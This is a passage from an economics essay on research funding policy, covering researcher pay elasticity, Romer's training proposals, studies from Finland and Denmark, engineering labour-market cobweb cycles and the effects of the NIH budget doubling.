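That is useful to an official choosing between cancer and diabetes. It is too optimistic for a government that wants to expand the whole NIH budget, because doing so would raise pay in every area at once. In the earlier example, with η at 1 and labour at 70% of costs, a general budget increase buys about 65% of the research it would have bought at constant pay, so $10 million would produce about 1.8 extra patents instead of 2.7. This correction is rough because nobody knows whether the last researcher hired adds as many patents as the average one.

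Fieldhouse and Mertens avoid the problem almost completely, because they compare the whole country with itself over time. If federal programmes had only lured researchers away from companies, the companies would have done less research, and that loss would have held down the same national productivity figure. The total number of researchers also rose, by as much as 0.5% between three and eight years after a non-defence increase that raised government research capital by 1%, and the number of new science and engineering doctorates was more than 1% higher after about ten years. These are extra people, so an unrecorded pay rise can't explain them. The number of researchers later fell back, probably because the government had by then reversed much of the increase.

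They did not estimate how much researchers' pay rose, so these figures don't give a value for η. Pay capture may also make their estimated return higher than the taxpayer's. Like the NIH study, they adjusted research spending with a research-specific price index, in their case one for government research and software. Suppose a third of a budget increase goes to higher pay, the top of Goolsbee's range, and the index removes all of it. A return of 171% on the research is then a return of about 114% on the money spent. If half of the increase went to pay, the return would be about 86%, still seven times the CBO's figure for infrastructure.

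## The case for paying to train researchers first

When higher pay absorbs part of a research budget, it is because researchers are scarce, and a government can reduce that scarcity directly by training more of them. Romer thought the United States had lost sight of this. He considered the creation of computer science as a university discipline in the 1960s a great success of government policy. But in the twenty years before he wrote, the government had mostly paid companies to do more research. The research tax credit and the Small Business Innovation Research programme each cost about $1 billion a year, and the Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of companies' projects, cost another $300 million to $400 million. These programmes subsidised demand for scientists, so they could produce much more research only if universities trained more scientists in response. Romer complained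 that nobody had checked whether universities would.

### Why universities were slow to respond

The science departments that sent Romer's research assistant no salary figures could have collected them. Seven of the top ten law schools supplied salary figures by the second request. Harvey Mudd, a specialist science college, published median salaries for its graduates, as did MIT and Caltech, though Harvard and Stanford apparently did not.

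Romer suspected that specialist colleges were more open because they had no reason to keep students out of science. At a general university, other departments resist giving up staff, so if a rise in scientists' pay brings a rush of students into physics, the easiest response is to make a physics degree harder to finish. This keeps the physicists' teaching loads down, and they can say they are protecting standards. Other departments can attract students by giving better marks.

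This would explain why only about half of mathematics students at selective universities got an A or a B, compared with 80% in history and 75% in economics and political science. The mathematics courses were ones that students take when a school exam result lets them skip introductory calculus, so weak students are an unlikely explanation. But mathematics may be easier to mark strictly, and the grades don't show that universities wanted to turn anyone away.

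Engineering degrees are better evidence. US universities awarded about as many bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1995 as in 1981, but 1.7 times as many master's degrees. Romer suggested that departments gain by expanding only the master's course if they keep part of the tuition from master's students but none from undergraduates. Weak demand for engineers can't easily explain the difference, because it would have held back both degrees.

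Foreign students took many of the new graduate places. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates they earned each year more than doubled, while the number earned by US citizens rose by about 20%. Romer concluded that too few Americans had the undergraduate degrees needed for graduate study. Another possibility is that Americans with science degrees had better-paid options than several more years of study, while a US doctorate gave foreign students a way into the American job market. In that case, training more science undergraduates would not produce many more American doctorates.

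Romer complained that doctoral training prepared people for the wrong jobs. Among students who relied mainly on federal money, the share with a traineeship (a grant meant for their education) fell from 25% to 15% between 1980 and 1995, while the share who worked as research assistants rose from 55% to 63%. Assistants learn by working on a professor's project, which prepares them better for becoming a professor than for working in a company. But Romer was wary of changing this system because he feared that making a doctorate more like a business degree would weaken the commitment that leads scientists to accept lower pay.

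### Romer's three programmes

Romer proposed that the government spend as much on the supply of scientists as on the demand for them, or $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year. He aimed to raise the share of 24-year-old Americans with a degree in natural science or engineering from 5.4% to 8% by 2010 and 10% by 2020. Britain had raised its share from 2.9% in 1975 to 8.5%, so such a rise was possible.

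About $1 billion a year would go on training grants for universities that produced more science and engineering graduates. Reaching 8% would require roughly 100,000 more graduates a year on top of the existing 200,000, so the grants would come to about $10,000 for each additional graduate. Romer was sure that this would persuade universities to stop discouraging science students. It might not be enough, since it amounts to $2,500 for each year of a four-year degree, and some universities would need new laboratories and staff. The government would also have to work out which graduates were additional. If it paid for all 300,000, universities would receive about $3,300 for each.

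A university could also collect the money by relabelling other degrees as science or by making its courses easier. Romer's second programme, a set of national achievement tests for undergraduates, would help to expose this. He modelled them on the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take for university credit. Students and employers could see from the scores what people at each university had learned.

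The third programme was a fellowship of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could take to any university and any field of science or engineering. With 16,700 new fellows a year, the government would support about 50,000 at a time, again for $1 billion. Because fellows would bring their own funding, they wouldn't depend on a professor's grant. Romer hoped universities would compete for them by offering new courses, perhaps in fields such as bioinformatics, where companies were hiring.

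He suggested offering the fellowships to students finishing high school, on condition that they first complete a science or engineering degree. The government would choose them at random from a group such as the 100,000 or more who pass the Advanced Placement calculus exam each year. Comparing those who got an offer with those who didn't would show how many people the money had drawn into science. Without that comparison, the government could unknowingly spend $60,000 each on thousands of students who would have gone to graduate school anyway.

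### The same budget spent on grants or training

A demand subsidy makes research more expensive for every employer, while a supply subsidy makes it cheaper. Suppose a country has 100,000 researchers who earn $100,000 each, η is 0.5, and the government has $100 million a year to spend. It can give laboratories grants on top of the $10 billion they already spend on pay, or it can train 500 people a year at $200,000 each. Training takes five years, and only half of the students add to the number of researchers, because the others leave research or would have trained anyway.

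| | Extra researchers with grants | Pay with grants | Extra researchers with training | Pay with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 330 | $100,700 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Year 10 | 330 | $100,700 | 830 | $99,200 |
| Year 15 | 330 | $100,700 | 1,660 | $98,400 |

The grants pay for about 990 researchers, but because pay has risen, the laboratories' original $10 billion now employs 660 fewer. The training programme has added 2,500 researchers by year 15. Pay falls and some other researchers leave, so the total rises by only 1,660. The laboratories employ all of them for the same $10 billion they were spending before. If the government then ends both programmes, the gain from the grants disappears, but the people it trained can keep working for decades.

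The comparison depends most on two assumptions, the value of η and the share of students who add to the supply of researchers. If η is 3, grants add about 750 researchers by year 15 and training adds only about 620, because grants attract many more people and newly trained researchers displace more of those already in research. If η is 0.5, the share of students who add to the supply can fall from a half to about a tenth before training does worse than grants in year 15.

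Existing researchers earn $1,600 a year less under the training programme and $700 more under the grants. This gives them a financial reason to prefer grants, which a government should consider when it asks them how to spend the money.

### Finland's technical universities

It is harder to tell whether training people produces inventions, because those who choose engineering may have been inventive to begin with. The spread of engineering education in Finland provides a way to separate the effect of training from that of prior inventiveness. Until 1959 only Helsinki and Turku had universities that taught engineering. Oulu then began to offer it, followed by Tampere in 1965 and Lappeenranta in 1969. A person born in Oulu in 1945 could study engineering close to home, but one born there ten years earlier had to move more than 600 kilometres.

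In *Education and Invention*, Toivanen and Väänänen (2011) compared people by the distance from their birthplace to the nearest technical university when they turned 18. Being 100 kilometres closer raised the chance of getting a university engineering degree by about a tenth. People who became engineers because a university was closer each obtained about 0.3 more US patents between 1988 and 1996 than they otherwise would have. A simple comparison of engineers with everybody else shows a difference of only about 0.12. The new universities therefore seem to have drawn in people who were more inventive than the usual engineering student.

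That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.6. It adjusts for fathers' education, which leaves distance a fairly weak predictor of who becomes an engineer. Without that adjustment, the estimate is 0.23 and much more precise, but it may partly reflect differences between families who live near universities and those who don't.

The province around Oulu shows a similar pattern. Among people who turned 18 in the nine years before the university began teaching engineering, 0.7% became engineers and 0.04% became inventors. For the nine years afterwards, the shares were 2.2% and 0.19%, so there was about one extra inventor for every ten extra engineers. Around Helsinki, which already had a technical university, there was only one extra inventor for every 24 extra engineers over the same period.

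Toivanen and Väänänen calculated that Finnish inventors would have had 13% to 20% fewer US patents without the three new universities. In their later summary, *Does education lead to more innovation?* (2013), they gave only the 20% figure and added that further research was needed to establish whether the results hold outside postwar Finland.

The true effect of training could be smaller. As Van Reenen points out, universities also do research and work with local companies, so some of the patents may be due more to the professors than to the graduates. The study also compares individuals, which raises the same problem as comparing firms. An engineer from Oulu may have taken a research job that would otherwise have gone to one from Helsinki. In the example above, a third of the new researchers replace others in this way.

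### Student support and PhD places in Denmark

A government can pay students' costs or create more places for them. *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2024) compares both policies with a research subsidy, using a model of the economy fitted to Danish records. The records include scores from the IQ tests that Danish men take for military service.

People in the model differ in talent, family money and how much they like research. Universities have a fixed number of PhD places and give them to the most talented applicants who can afford to study. Only people with a PhD do research, and the more talented ones have better ideas. Supporting students financially brings in talented people from poorer families. A research subsidy leads researchers to buy more equipment and makes research careers more profitable, which attracts talented people who would have done something else. Adding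 places lets in more people, but they are less talented than those already admitted.

Akcigit and colleagues gave each policy the same budget, about 0.25% of GDP, and calculated its long-run effect.

| Policy | Rise in the growth rate | Average IQ percentile of PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 83 |
| 10% research subsidy | 6.4% | 84 |
| Support for students | 9.6% | 87 |
| More PhD places | 3.8% | 78 |

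The growth rate was 1% a year to start with, so even student support raises it only to about 1.1%.

Student support, which resembles Romer's fellowships, raises growth 1.5 times as much as a research subsidy does, which supports his case. But adding PhD places, the only one of the three policies that increases the number of researchers, raises growth the least, which goes against him. His training grants were closer to this policy, though they were for undergraduates.

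In the model, the best mix of spending depends on the budget. A government with up to 0.6% of GDP to spend should put it all into student support. Beyond that, it has fully paid for everyone who wants a PhD and should start to subsidise research as well. With 1% of GDP, the best split is 58% for students and 42% for research subsidies. With 2%, it is 46% for research subsidies, 35% for students and 19% for new places.

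The model passed one demanding test. From 2002, Denmark introduced research and student subsidies and told universities to take more PhD students. The annual intake doubled from about 1,200 to 2,400, and the average IQ of new students fell by about six percentile points over ten years. Akcigit and colleagues had fitted the model to data from before the reform, and it predicted almost the same fall.

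Its estimate that about two thirds of potential students can't afford a PhD, counting living costs and lost earnings as well as fees, is harder to accept. The model derives this figure from the spread of fathers' incomes, not from evidence of people who gave up a PhD for lack of money. If everyone could afford to study, student support would achieve nothing. *Parental Education and Invention*, a study of 1.45 million Finns and their parents, gives some reason for doubt. Children of richer parents were more likely to become inventors, but much of the difference disappeared after adjusting for the parents' education. A fellowship can replace a parent's money but not what the parent knows about universities. But Akcigit and colleagues found that family income still mattered among Danes whose parents had PhDs.

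### Graduates who leave research

Training adds nothing to research if graduates take other kinds of jobs. Van Reenen describes Bianchi and Giorcelli's study of Italy, where a change in entry requirements greatly increased the number of science and engineering graduates. Innovation rose, especially in medicine, chemistry and information technology, but many of the graduates went into fields such as finance.

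A government can reduce this leakage by paying for training that is closer to research. In Denmark, 9.8% of people with a PhD have a patent, compared with 0.7% of those whose highest qualification is a college degree. Some of that gap reflects the kind of person who does a PhD, but a programme for doctoral students should still lose fewer people than one for undergraduates. It would also reach fewer people, and it can't help if the problem is that too few undergraduates qualify for a doctorate, as Romer believed.

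### Whether newcomers are as able

Denmark's new PhD students had lower IQs on average, while Finland's new engineers seem to have been unusually inventive. These findings are compatible, because Denmark mainly added places, so universities admitted lower-ranked applicants. Finland added places too, but it also removed a barrier that had kept some able people from applying.

Many people who could become researchers may never do so. Van Reenen discusses work by Bell and colleagues on American inventors, which found that children from the richest 1% of families were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children.

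An expansion can succeed even if average ability falls, because the people it adds only have to contribute enough to justify the cost of training them. The larger Danish cohorts produced fewer patents per person but more in total.

### The wait for results

In the Danish model, student support takes about nine years to overtake a research subsidy, and the education policies need more than ten years to reach half of their eventual effect on growth. The subsidy works sooner in the model because existing researchers can buy equipment immediately. Van Reenen cites a Norwegian study which found that areas where the government opened science and engineering colleges in the 1970s did more research about a decade later.

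Immigration is the fastest way to increase supply, and Van Reenen thinks it is particularly good value because another country has already paid for the researchers' education. Immigrants make up about 14% of the US workforce but 52% of people with science and engineering doctorates. Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle, whom he cites, found that a one-percentage-point rise in immigrant graduates' share of the population increased patents per person by 9% to 18%. But a study that used visa lotteries found smaller effects than earlier work on the same visas, and another found that American mathematicians published less after the fall of the Soviet Union. Immigration also moves researchers from one country to another, so the world gains less than the receiving country does.

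### Doctorates without jobs

When Romer wrote, many American scientists thought there were already too many PhDs. In the life sciences, the share of people still in a temporary postdoctoral post three or four years after their doctorate rose from 6% in 1973 to 29% in 1995. The share without a permanent full-time job in science or engineering after five or six years rose from 11% to 39%. A National Research Council report recommended slower growth in the number of graduate students.

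Romer replied that too many people were trained for university posts, while companies still needed scientists. He wanted more PhDs to have skills that companies could use and more people to have other kinds of graduate training, but he did not want more PhDs in total. His reply is convincing for engineering and computer science, where new PhDs were still finding good jobs, but less so for biology. If companies had badly wanted biologists, they could have hired and retrained postdocs, and fewer would have stayed in temporary posts.

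Subsidizing the training of researchers works partly by creating a surplus of them, which lowers their pay and makes research cheaper. People who spent eight years on a doctorate bear much of that loss in pay. Younger students who hear about it may avoid science, and Romer accepted that some undergraduates might already have been doing so.

But the surplus in biology came largely from research grants that paid for graduate assistants, so stopping training programmes would not have prevented it. Federal research money had grown faster in the life sciences than in any other field over the previous decade.

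## The case for steady growth over surges

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the NIH's budget, then stopped raising it. By 2006, a scientist applying for a first NIH grant was less likely to get one than before the doubling. Economists who study such surges think the pace of research funding can matter as much as the amount.

### Why a shortage can last for years

The United States seemed to be short of engineers and scientists for much of the period after the Second World War. In the textbook account, a shortage ends because employers raise pay, which attracts more applicants and leads some employers to hire fewer people. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, attributed the persistent shortage to demand that rose so fast that pay always lagged behind.

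Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked through the mathematics, assuming that employers raise pay in proportion to their vacancies. Suppose employers want 1,000 more engineers every year, and each extra $1,000 of pay reduces vacancies by 500, because some employers drop out and some engineers come forward. Pay then has to rise by $2,000 a year to stop vacancies from growing. If employers raise pay by $500 a year for every 1,000 vacancies, pay rises that fast only when there are 4,000 vacancies. Vacancies stay at that level for as long as demand keeps growing, and pay keeps rising but is always $8,000 too low to fill them.

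If employers reacted twice as fast, they would have only 2,000 vacancies, but pay would still rise by $2,000 a year. In Arrow's model, the shortage also spreads to related fields and raises pay there, though demand in those fields has not grown, because physicists, for example, can do some of an engineer's work.

A minister who hears complaints of a shortage of researchers while the research budget is growing can't tell whether too few people are in training. Employers may be slow to raise pay, in which case many of the vacancies will disappear when the budget stops growing.

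### The cobweb cycle

In Arrow's model, people respond to higher pay immediately. Richard Freeman added the years students spend at university, and in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* he applied the idea to the US engineering market from 1948 to 1972. In a cobweb cycle, shortages and gluts alternate because students choose a field based on current pay but enter the market years later.

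A hypothetical country normally trains 1,000 engineers a year on a four-year course, and their starting pay is normally $60,000. Starting pay rises by $2,000 for every 100 graduates employers are short and falls by $2,000 for every 100 too many. Each $1,000 of extra pay attracts 40 more students. The government launches a four-year programme that needs 300 more engineers a year.

| Years | New graduates each year | Starting pay | Students enrolling each year |
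|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (programme running) | 1,000 | $66,000 | 1,240 |
| 5–8 | 1,240 | $55,200 | 808 |
| 9–12 | 808 | $63,800 | 1,154 |
| 13–16 | 1,154 | $56,900 | 877 |

The students who enrolled when pay was $66,000 start to graduate in year 5, just after the programme has closed. Employers want 1,000 researchers but there are 1,240, so pay drops below its original level. The lower pay discourages new students, and by year 9 employers are short of researchers again, although demand hasn't changed since the programme ended.

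In this example the swings shrink, because 100 surplus graduates lower pay by $2,000, which keeps only 80 students away. If each $1,000 moved 60 students instead of 40, every swing would be bigger than the last. Another reason engineers' pay swings widely, according to Kuehn and Salzman, is that firms can't easily find substitutes for engineering skills.

A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated Freeman's analysis and extended it to 1986. The model closely matched actual enrolments. Research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' earnings both helped explain how many students chose engineering.

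Freeman and Salzman describe a more recent case in *Introduction to U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy*. After decades of little hiring, US companies needed many more petroleum engineers in the early 2000s and raised starting pay. By 2012 universities were producing five times as many as in 2005–06. Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, tried to limit student numbers because they feared a glut, but other departments took the students. Universities ended up producing more graduates than the industry was hiring, at about the time oil prices fell.

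A government that wants to buy more research normally wants the supply of researchers to be this responsive. But when students' response takes years to reach the job market, a stronger response also produces a larger glut. Immigration reduces the problem because employers can bring in foreign engineers within about a year. According to the National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), this hiring makes the cycles faster and the swings in pay smaller.

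### Whether students look ahead

The cobweb pattern occurs only if students keep mistakenly assuming that current pay will last. In the example, students who knew that the programme would last only four years would see no reason to enrol because of it. If they knew it was permanent, about 130 extra students would enrol each year instead of 240, because each would take into account how the others' enrolment would affect pay.

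Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering students look ahead to some extent. In their model, students compare the pay they expect over a whole career with what other professions offer. In an earlier version, described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, they tried several assumptions about what students base those expectations on, from current pay alone (the cobweb model) to estimates of future pay. They concluded that students seem to look forward, which would make enrolment less volatile than the cobweb model implies. Enrolment was still remarkably sensitive to career prospects.

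Contrary to Romer's training proposals, Ryoo and Rosen concluded that a government shouldn't subsidise technical talent ahead of demand unless it knows more about the future market than students and employers do. That is a fair warning about guessing which skills industry will want, but a government does know more than students about its own plans. If it intends to double research spending and will follow through, it can start training people before the jobs appear. The wider benefits of research may also justify a training subsidy, even if the government can't forecast demand better than anyone else.

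A model's fit to past data may not settle whether students look ahead. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* offers a comparison based on schoolteachers, in which a cobweb model fitted the data almost as well as one where people forecast sensibly, although the two behaved very differently in simulations. Ryoo and Rosen's result also concerns a market in which most jobs need only a bachelor's degree. When they presented an early version at a workshop, other participants doubted that it would apply to people with doctorates. A future biologist may have to guess what the market will look like seven years into a career, and turning points appear in the statistics only years later.

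The NIH doubling provided a test of the cobweb model's prediction that students respond to current conditions. In *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) found that students starting biomedical graduate programmes did. When biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1% relative to pay in other careers open to the same graduates, new enrolments rose by about 3.4%. Each extra student place that the NIH funded was associated with about one extra student that same year.

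The 3.4% is a rough estimate because the analysis uses annual figures for only about a dozen years. It is also not a value of the supply elasticity η, because it covers only newcomers rather than the whole workforce. US universities awarded about 8,300 biomedical doctorates a year in this period, equal to about 3% of the number of people in biomedical science jobs. Even if every extra student finished, a 3.4% larger intake would add only about 0.1% a year to that workforce.

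The effect of funded places is more worrying. Professors hire graduate students with their grants, so enrolment can overshoot even if students know exactly what scientists earn.

### Where the NIH's extra money went

In 1998 a bipartisan group in Congress wanted to double the NIH's budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose five years instead, and the Bush administration completed the increase in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the effects of the increase in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* The budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 76% increase after adjusting for consumer prices. NIH funding had grown by 40% over the previous decade.

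Adjusted for the price of biomedical research, the rise was 66%. Comparing this with the rise adjusted for consumer prices shows that research prices rose about 6% more than consumer prices in five years. Some of that gap might have occurred without the doubling, and the index may miss some pay rises. Still, the gap suggests that higher pay took a fairly small part of the money. Laboratories got many of their extra staff from abroad. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences rose by 18%, and much of the growth came from people born outside the United States, about half of whom had earned their doctorates elsewhere.

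The NIH used the money to award more and larger grants. Between 1998 and 2003, the total number of its research grants rose by 37% and their average size by 38%. The next table covers new projects under the R01, the NIH's standard grant for a scientist and a small team.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 | 20,651 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 | 3,961 |
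| Share of applications funded | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Average grant | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 | $383,000 |
| Submissions per grant won | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

So many more scientists applied that the success rate hardly changed. Between 1998 and 2003, the number of R01 and similar grants going to people who had held one before rose by 20%, while the number going to first-time winners rose by 11%.

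Young scientists had been losing ground for decades. The average age at a first R01 was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or under won 22% of R01s in 1980 and 3% in 2005, while the share going to those aged 45 or over rose from 22% to 77%. The ageing of the profession explains part of this, but even after allowing for it, a young scientist's odds of winning an R01 relative to an older one's fell more than tenfold. Freeman and Van Reenen fault the NIH for not using the extra money from the doubling to reverse the trend, though they don't blame the doubling for causing it, since it began long before.

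It is also hard to show that the doubling produced more science. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at the same steady rate as before. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the country's basic research budget without producing a larger share of its scientific articles. But papers can take years to appear, a count doesn't measure their quality, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the money.

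### What happened when growth stopped

The NIH's budget grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then not at all in the next two years. Because prices kept rising, by 2007 the NIH could buy 10.9% less research than at its peak, according to the biomedical price index. By Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, this undid only about a quarter of the earlier increase, although they wrote that it undid much of it. The NIH could still buy nearly 50% more research than in 1998.

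Applicants nevertheless did worse than before the doubling. In 2006 the NIH gave 1,384 R01 and similar grants to first-time winners, down from 1,545 in 1998, and the success rate of applicants seeking their first such grant had fallen from 22.7% to 14.7%. Established researchers also won slightly fewer grants than in 1998.

Spending on new grants can fall after a surge even if the budget isn't cut, because grants last several years and an agency has already promised most of its budget. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on four-year grants. A quarter of the grants end each year, which frees $25 million for new ones. If the budget rises to $120 million, the agency can spend $45 million on new grants that year. If the budget then stays at $120 million, only $25 million is free the following year, so spending on new grants falls by 44%. The NIH was in this position in 2006, when it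 was paying for nearly 47,000 research grants, 39% more than in 1998, and each cost more.

Scientists responded to the shortage of grants by writing more applications. Freeman and Van Reenen explain why with a simple model. A second application helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds. If each has a probability p of success, the chance of that is p(1 − p). Suppose a grant is worth five times the effort of writing an application. A second application is then worth writing when p(1 − p) is above 20%. For a strong scientist with an 80% chance of success, p(1 − p) is 16%, so she writes only one. If the agency cuts its awards and her chance falls to 60%, p(1 − p) rises to 24%, and she writes two.

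The best researchers then spend more time on applications and less on research or reviewing other people's proposals. Most grant winners in 2007 had to revise and resubmit their applications, which Freeman and Van Reenen think delayed projects by perhaps a year.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) had a similar experience while its budget was still growing. Between 1997 and 2006, it raised its average grant by 72%, partly so that scientists wouldn't have to write so many proposals, but awarded only 13% more grants. Scientists instead submitted 58% more proposals. The success rate fell from 30% to 21%, and the average number of proposals winners submitted for each grant rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

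People who trained during the boom were the worst affected. Blume-Kohout and Clack describe how students who enrolled when money was plentiful graduated as it ran short, because a biomedical doctorate usually takes more than five years. From 2006 the number of new PhDs generally exceeded the growth in jobs that used them. Graduates spent longer as postdocs and started on lower relative pay, and many left scientific research. The end of the doubling can't account for all of this, because the 2008 recession made it worse, as older professors put off retiring and more graduates went into further study to avoid the job market.

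Job prospects were already getting worse before the doubling. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger number in the 2000s to do so. The life sciences had 0.77 postdocs for every tenured professor in 1999, up from 0.54 in 1987. The number of senior faculty grew by 13% during the doubling, nearly as much as the number of postdocs, so the boom added only a little to the imbalance. Established scientists also suffered, as the NIH cut the number of research leaders in its own laboratories by 9%.

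### The cost of growing quickly

Freeman and Van Reenen compare a research workforce to a stock of machinery. If K is the number of working scientists, I the number who enter each year and δ the share who leave, then

K this year = I + (1 − δ) × K last year.

If 5% of a country's 10,000 scientists leave each year, it needs 500 new ones a year to keep the number constant. Suppose it wants to grow to 12,000. If it does so in two years, it needs 1,500 newcomers in the first year and 1,550 in the second, but only 600 a year after that, so openings for young scientists fall by more than 60% once it reaches its target. If it takes ten years, it needs between 700 and 790 newcomers a year, and openings then fall by about a quarter.

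Rapid growth also disrupts research. Senior scientists have to build laboratories and train new staff while doing their own work, and Freeman and Van Reenen assume that building five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of building one. Economists often assume that this disruption, which they call adjustment costs, rises with the square of the yearly change, so spreading the same growth over twice as many years halves the total. On that assumption, doubling the NIH's budget in five years caused twice as much disruption as the ten-year plan would have.

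Slower growth also means less research in the meantime. Doubling a $14 billion budget in equal steps over ten years would have given the NIH about $35 billion less over the decade than doubling it in five and holding it there. Freeman and Van Reenen accepted in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article for general readers in Issues in Science and Technology, that a sharp increase is sometimes better. It would be better if most of the cost of growth were fixed, whatever the speed, though they consider this unlikely for a whole research system. A government facing an epidemic could also reasonably accept a lot of disruption to get results sooner. The NIH surge's harm to careers is much better documented than any loss of scientific output.

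### What a boom leaves behind

A surge can still benefit research after the money has gone. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, describe how scientists' and engineers' pay overshot as the government expanded and then shrank large programmes such as the Apollo moon landings, the Energy Department's work on synthetic fuels, and the "Star Wars" missile defence project. The high pay, and the expectation of more to come, brought people into training. When the programmes shrank, those people still had their skills, and companies could hire them for less than they would otherwise have paid. David and Hall argue that these people add to private research for a long time, even though they earn less than they had hoped.

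The benefit is easy to overlook because companies hire more researchers just as public spending falls. A simple comparison of the two over time can therefore look like evidence that public research displaces private research.

The best historical example is the expansion after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Federal research spending rose greatly between 1956 and 1962. Freeman and Van Reenen note that most of the available scientists were American, so their pay rose sharply, and that this drew more Americans into science. The research share of the labour force nearly tripled between 1950 and the late 1960s and then levelled off. Freeman and Van Reenen expect a future surge to raise scientists' pay less and their numbers more than the Sputnik expansion did, because laboratories can now recruit worldwide.

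David and Hall's argument holds only if the people who trained in the boom stay in research. Freeman and Van Reenen expected most of the NIH's postdocs to find research jobs outside universities, which supports the argument, but the biomedical graduates who left research are no longer available to private laboratories either. Like a training subsidy, a glut makes researchers cheaper to hire at their own expense, and a government could get the same researchers by training them at a steady rate. If students avoid the field because of the bust, the government may also have to offer more to attract them next time.

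### Steadier budgets and younger scientists

Freeman and Van Reenen propose that a government choose what share of GDP it wants to spend on research and move there gradually, instead of setting a target such as doubling. But Congress sets budgets annually and can't easily bind future Congresses, so they suggest adding a small payment to every grant during good years, which universities would save as bridge funding for researchers when growth slows. They also propose diverting part of the money for research tax credits into a fund for basic research. They admit there is little evidence on how well either would work.

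Bridge funding could carry a laboratory from one grant to the next, but it would soon run out during a long decline in real funding. The NIH awarded about $74 billion in research grants from 1999 to 2003, and an extra 3% would have created a reserve of $2.2 billion. Restoring the NIH's lost buying power in 2007 would have taken roughly $2 billion for that year's grants alone, so the reserve would have lasted about a year. Larger cuts would exhaust such a fund faster. The OECD recorded a 7.8% real fall in US government research budgets for 2025 alone, which exceeds the NIH's 6.6% loss against consumer prices between 2004 and 2007.

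Freeman and Van Reenen also want agencies to favour a younger scientist over an equally good older one. Scientists learn from doing funded research as well as producing findings, and someone with thirty years left to work will use that knowledge for longer than someone with five. Giving people their own laboratories in their thirties instead of their forties would also make science a more attractive career. Younger scientists may be more creative, though the evidence is mixed. Breakthroughs mostly come from people in their thirties and forties, and the typical age has been rising because scientists have more to learn before they can make one.

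The argument from career length is weaker in a field that changes quickly, where much of what a scientist learns today will be out of date long before retirement. Older scientists may also pass on more of what they know to students. And an agency can favour the young only if it has new grants to give. In 2006 the NIH cut payments on its existing grants by 2.35% to fund more new researchers, but first-time winners received fewer grants that year than in any year since 1996.

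## How far the number of researchers responds to pay

Expanding research quickly costs less when new researchers become available quickly. If pay rises, extra research time can come from longer hours, from people in other jobs or fields, from abroad and eventually from new graduates. These responses take anywhere from weeks to a decade.

### Where extra researchers come from

Researchers can work longer hours almost at once. If 100 scientists go from 40 hours a week to 42, their laboratory gets the work of five more people, though the headcount is still 100. But a laboratory can't repeat this every year. Higher pay can also lead researchers to work fewer hours, because people who earn more can afford more time off.

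People who already have the training can move into research from other jobs within months. In the Dutch labour force survey for 2002, 34% of university graduates in science and engineering aged 25 to 55 worked in core research occupations, a broad category that included most mathematical, scientific and engineering jobs. Another 11% had managerial or similar posts. If one in twenty of the remaining 55% had moved into core research, the number of researchers would have risen by about 8%. But not everyone in that 55% could have done the work. The share in core research was 43% among graduates in their late twenties and 27% among those aged 45 to 54, and someone who left a laboratory fifteen years ago may need a lot of retraining.

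Higher pay also adds researchers by keeping people who would have left. About 2% of Dutch university graduates in research jobs left those jobs each year between 1994 and 2002. If a raise halved that rate and recruitment stayed the same, the country would have 1% more researchers after one year and nearly 10% more after ten.

Moving established scientists from one topic to another is harder. Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) examined NIH calls for applications on particular subjects and found that scientists needed the prospect of a lot of extra funding to shift even slightly from their usual work. Those who applied tended to be more productive, which may have made up for the extra cost. Still, a small field can struggle to recruit experienced people even when science as a whole has plenty of them.

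A government can also build up a new line of research by opening its own institutes, as Brazil did when it set up agricultural research centres from the 1970s. A study by Akerman and colleagues, reviewed in Fornaro's *The impact of R&D policies* (2026), found that the centres led to more research on Brazilian soils and crops, and that other institutions did not cut back their own research.

Recruiting from abroad takes about a year where the law allows it. Foreigners held only 4% of Dutch science and technology jobs in 2000, but 32% of scientific posts at the three Dutch technical universities in 2004. At Philips's Dutch research laboratories, they were about half of new recruits in 2002. A small country that can recruit abroad this way doesn't have to raise pay much to get more researchers.

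In the United States, how far the number of researchers responds to pay depends partly on who is hiring. Van Reenen reports that J-1 visas for exchange visitors rose from about 150,000 in 1991 to over 330,000 in 2015, and H-1B visas for skilled workers rose by 52,000 to 175,000. The growth was mostly at universities, government laboratories and non-profit research institutes, which the annual cap on H-1B visas doesn't cover. A company that raises its pay may attract more foreign applicants, but once the cap is reached it can't bring more of them into the country. So η is probably higher for American universities than for American companies.

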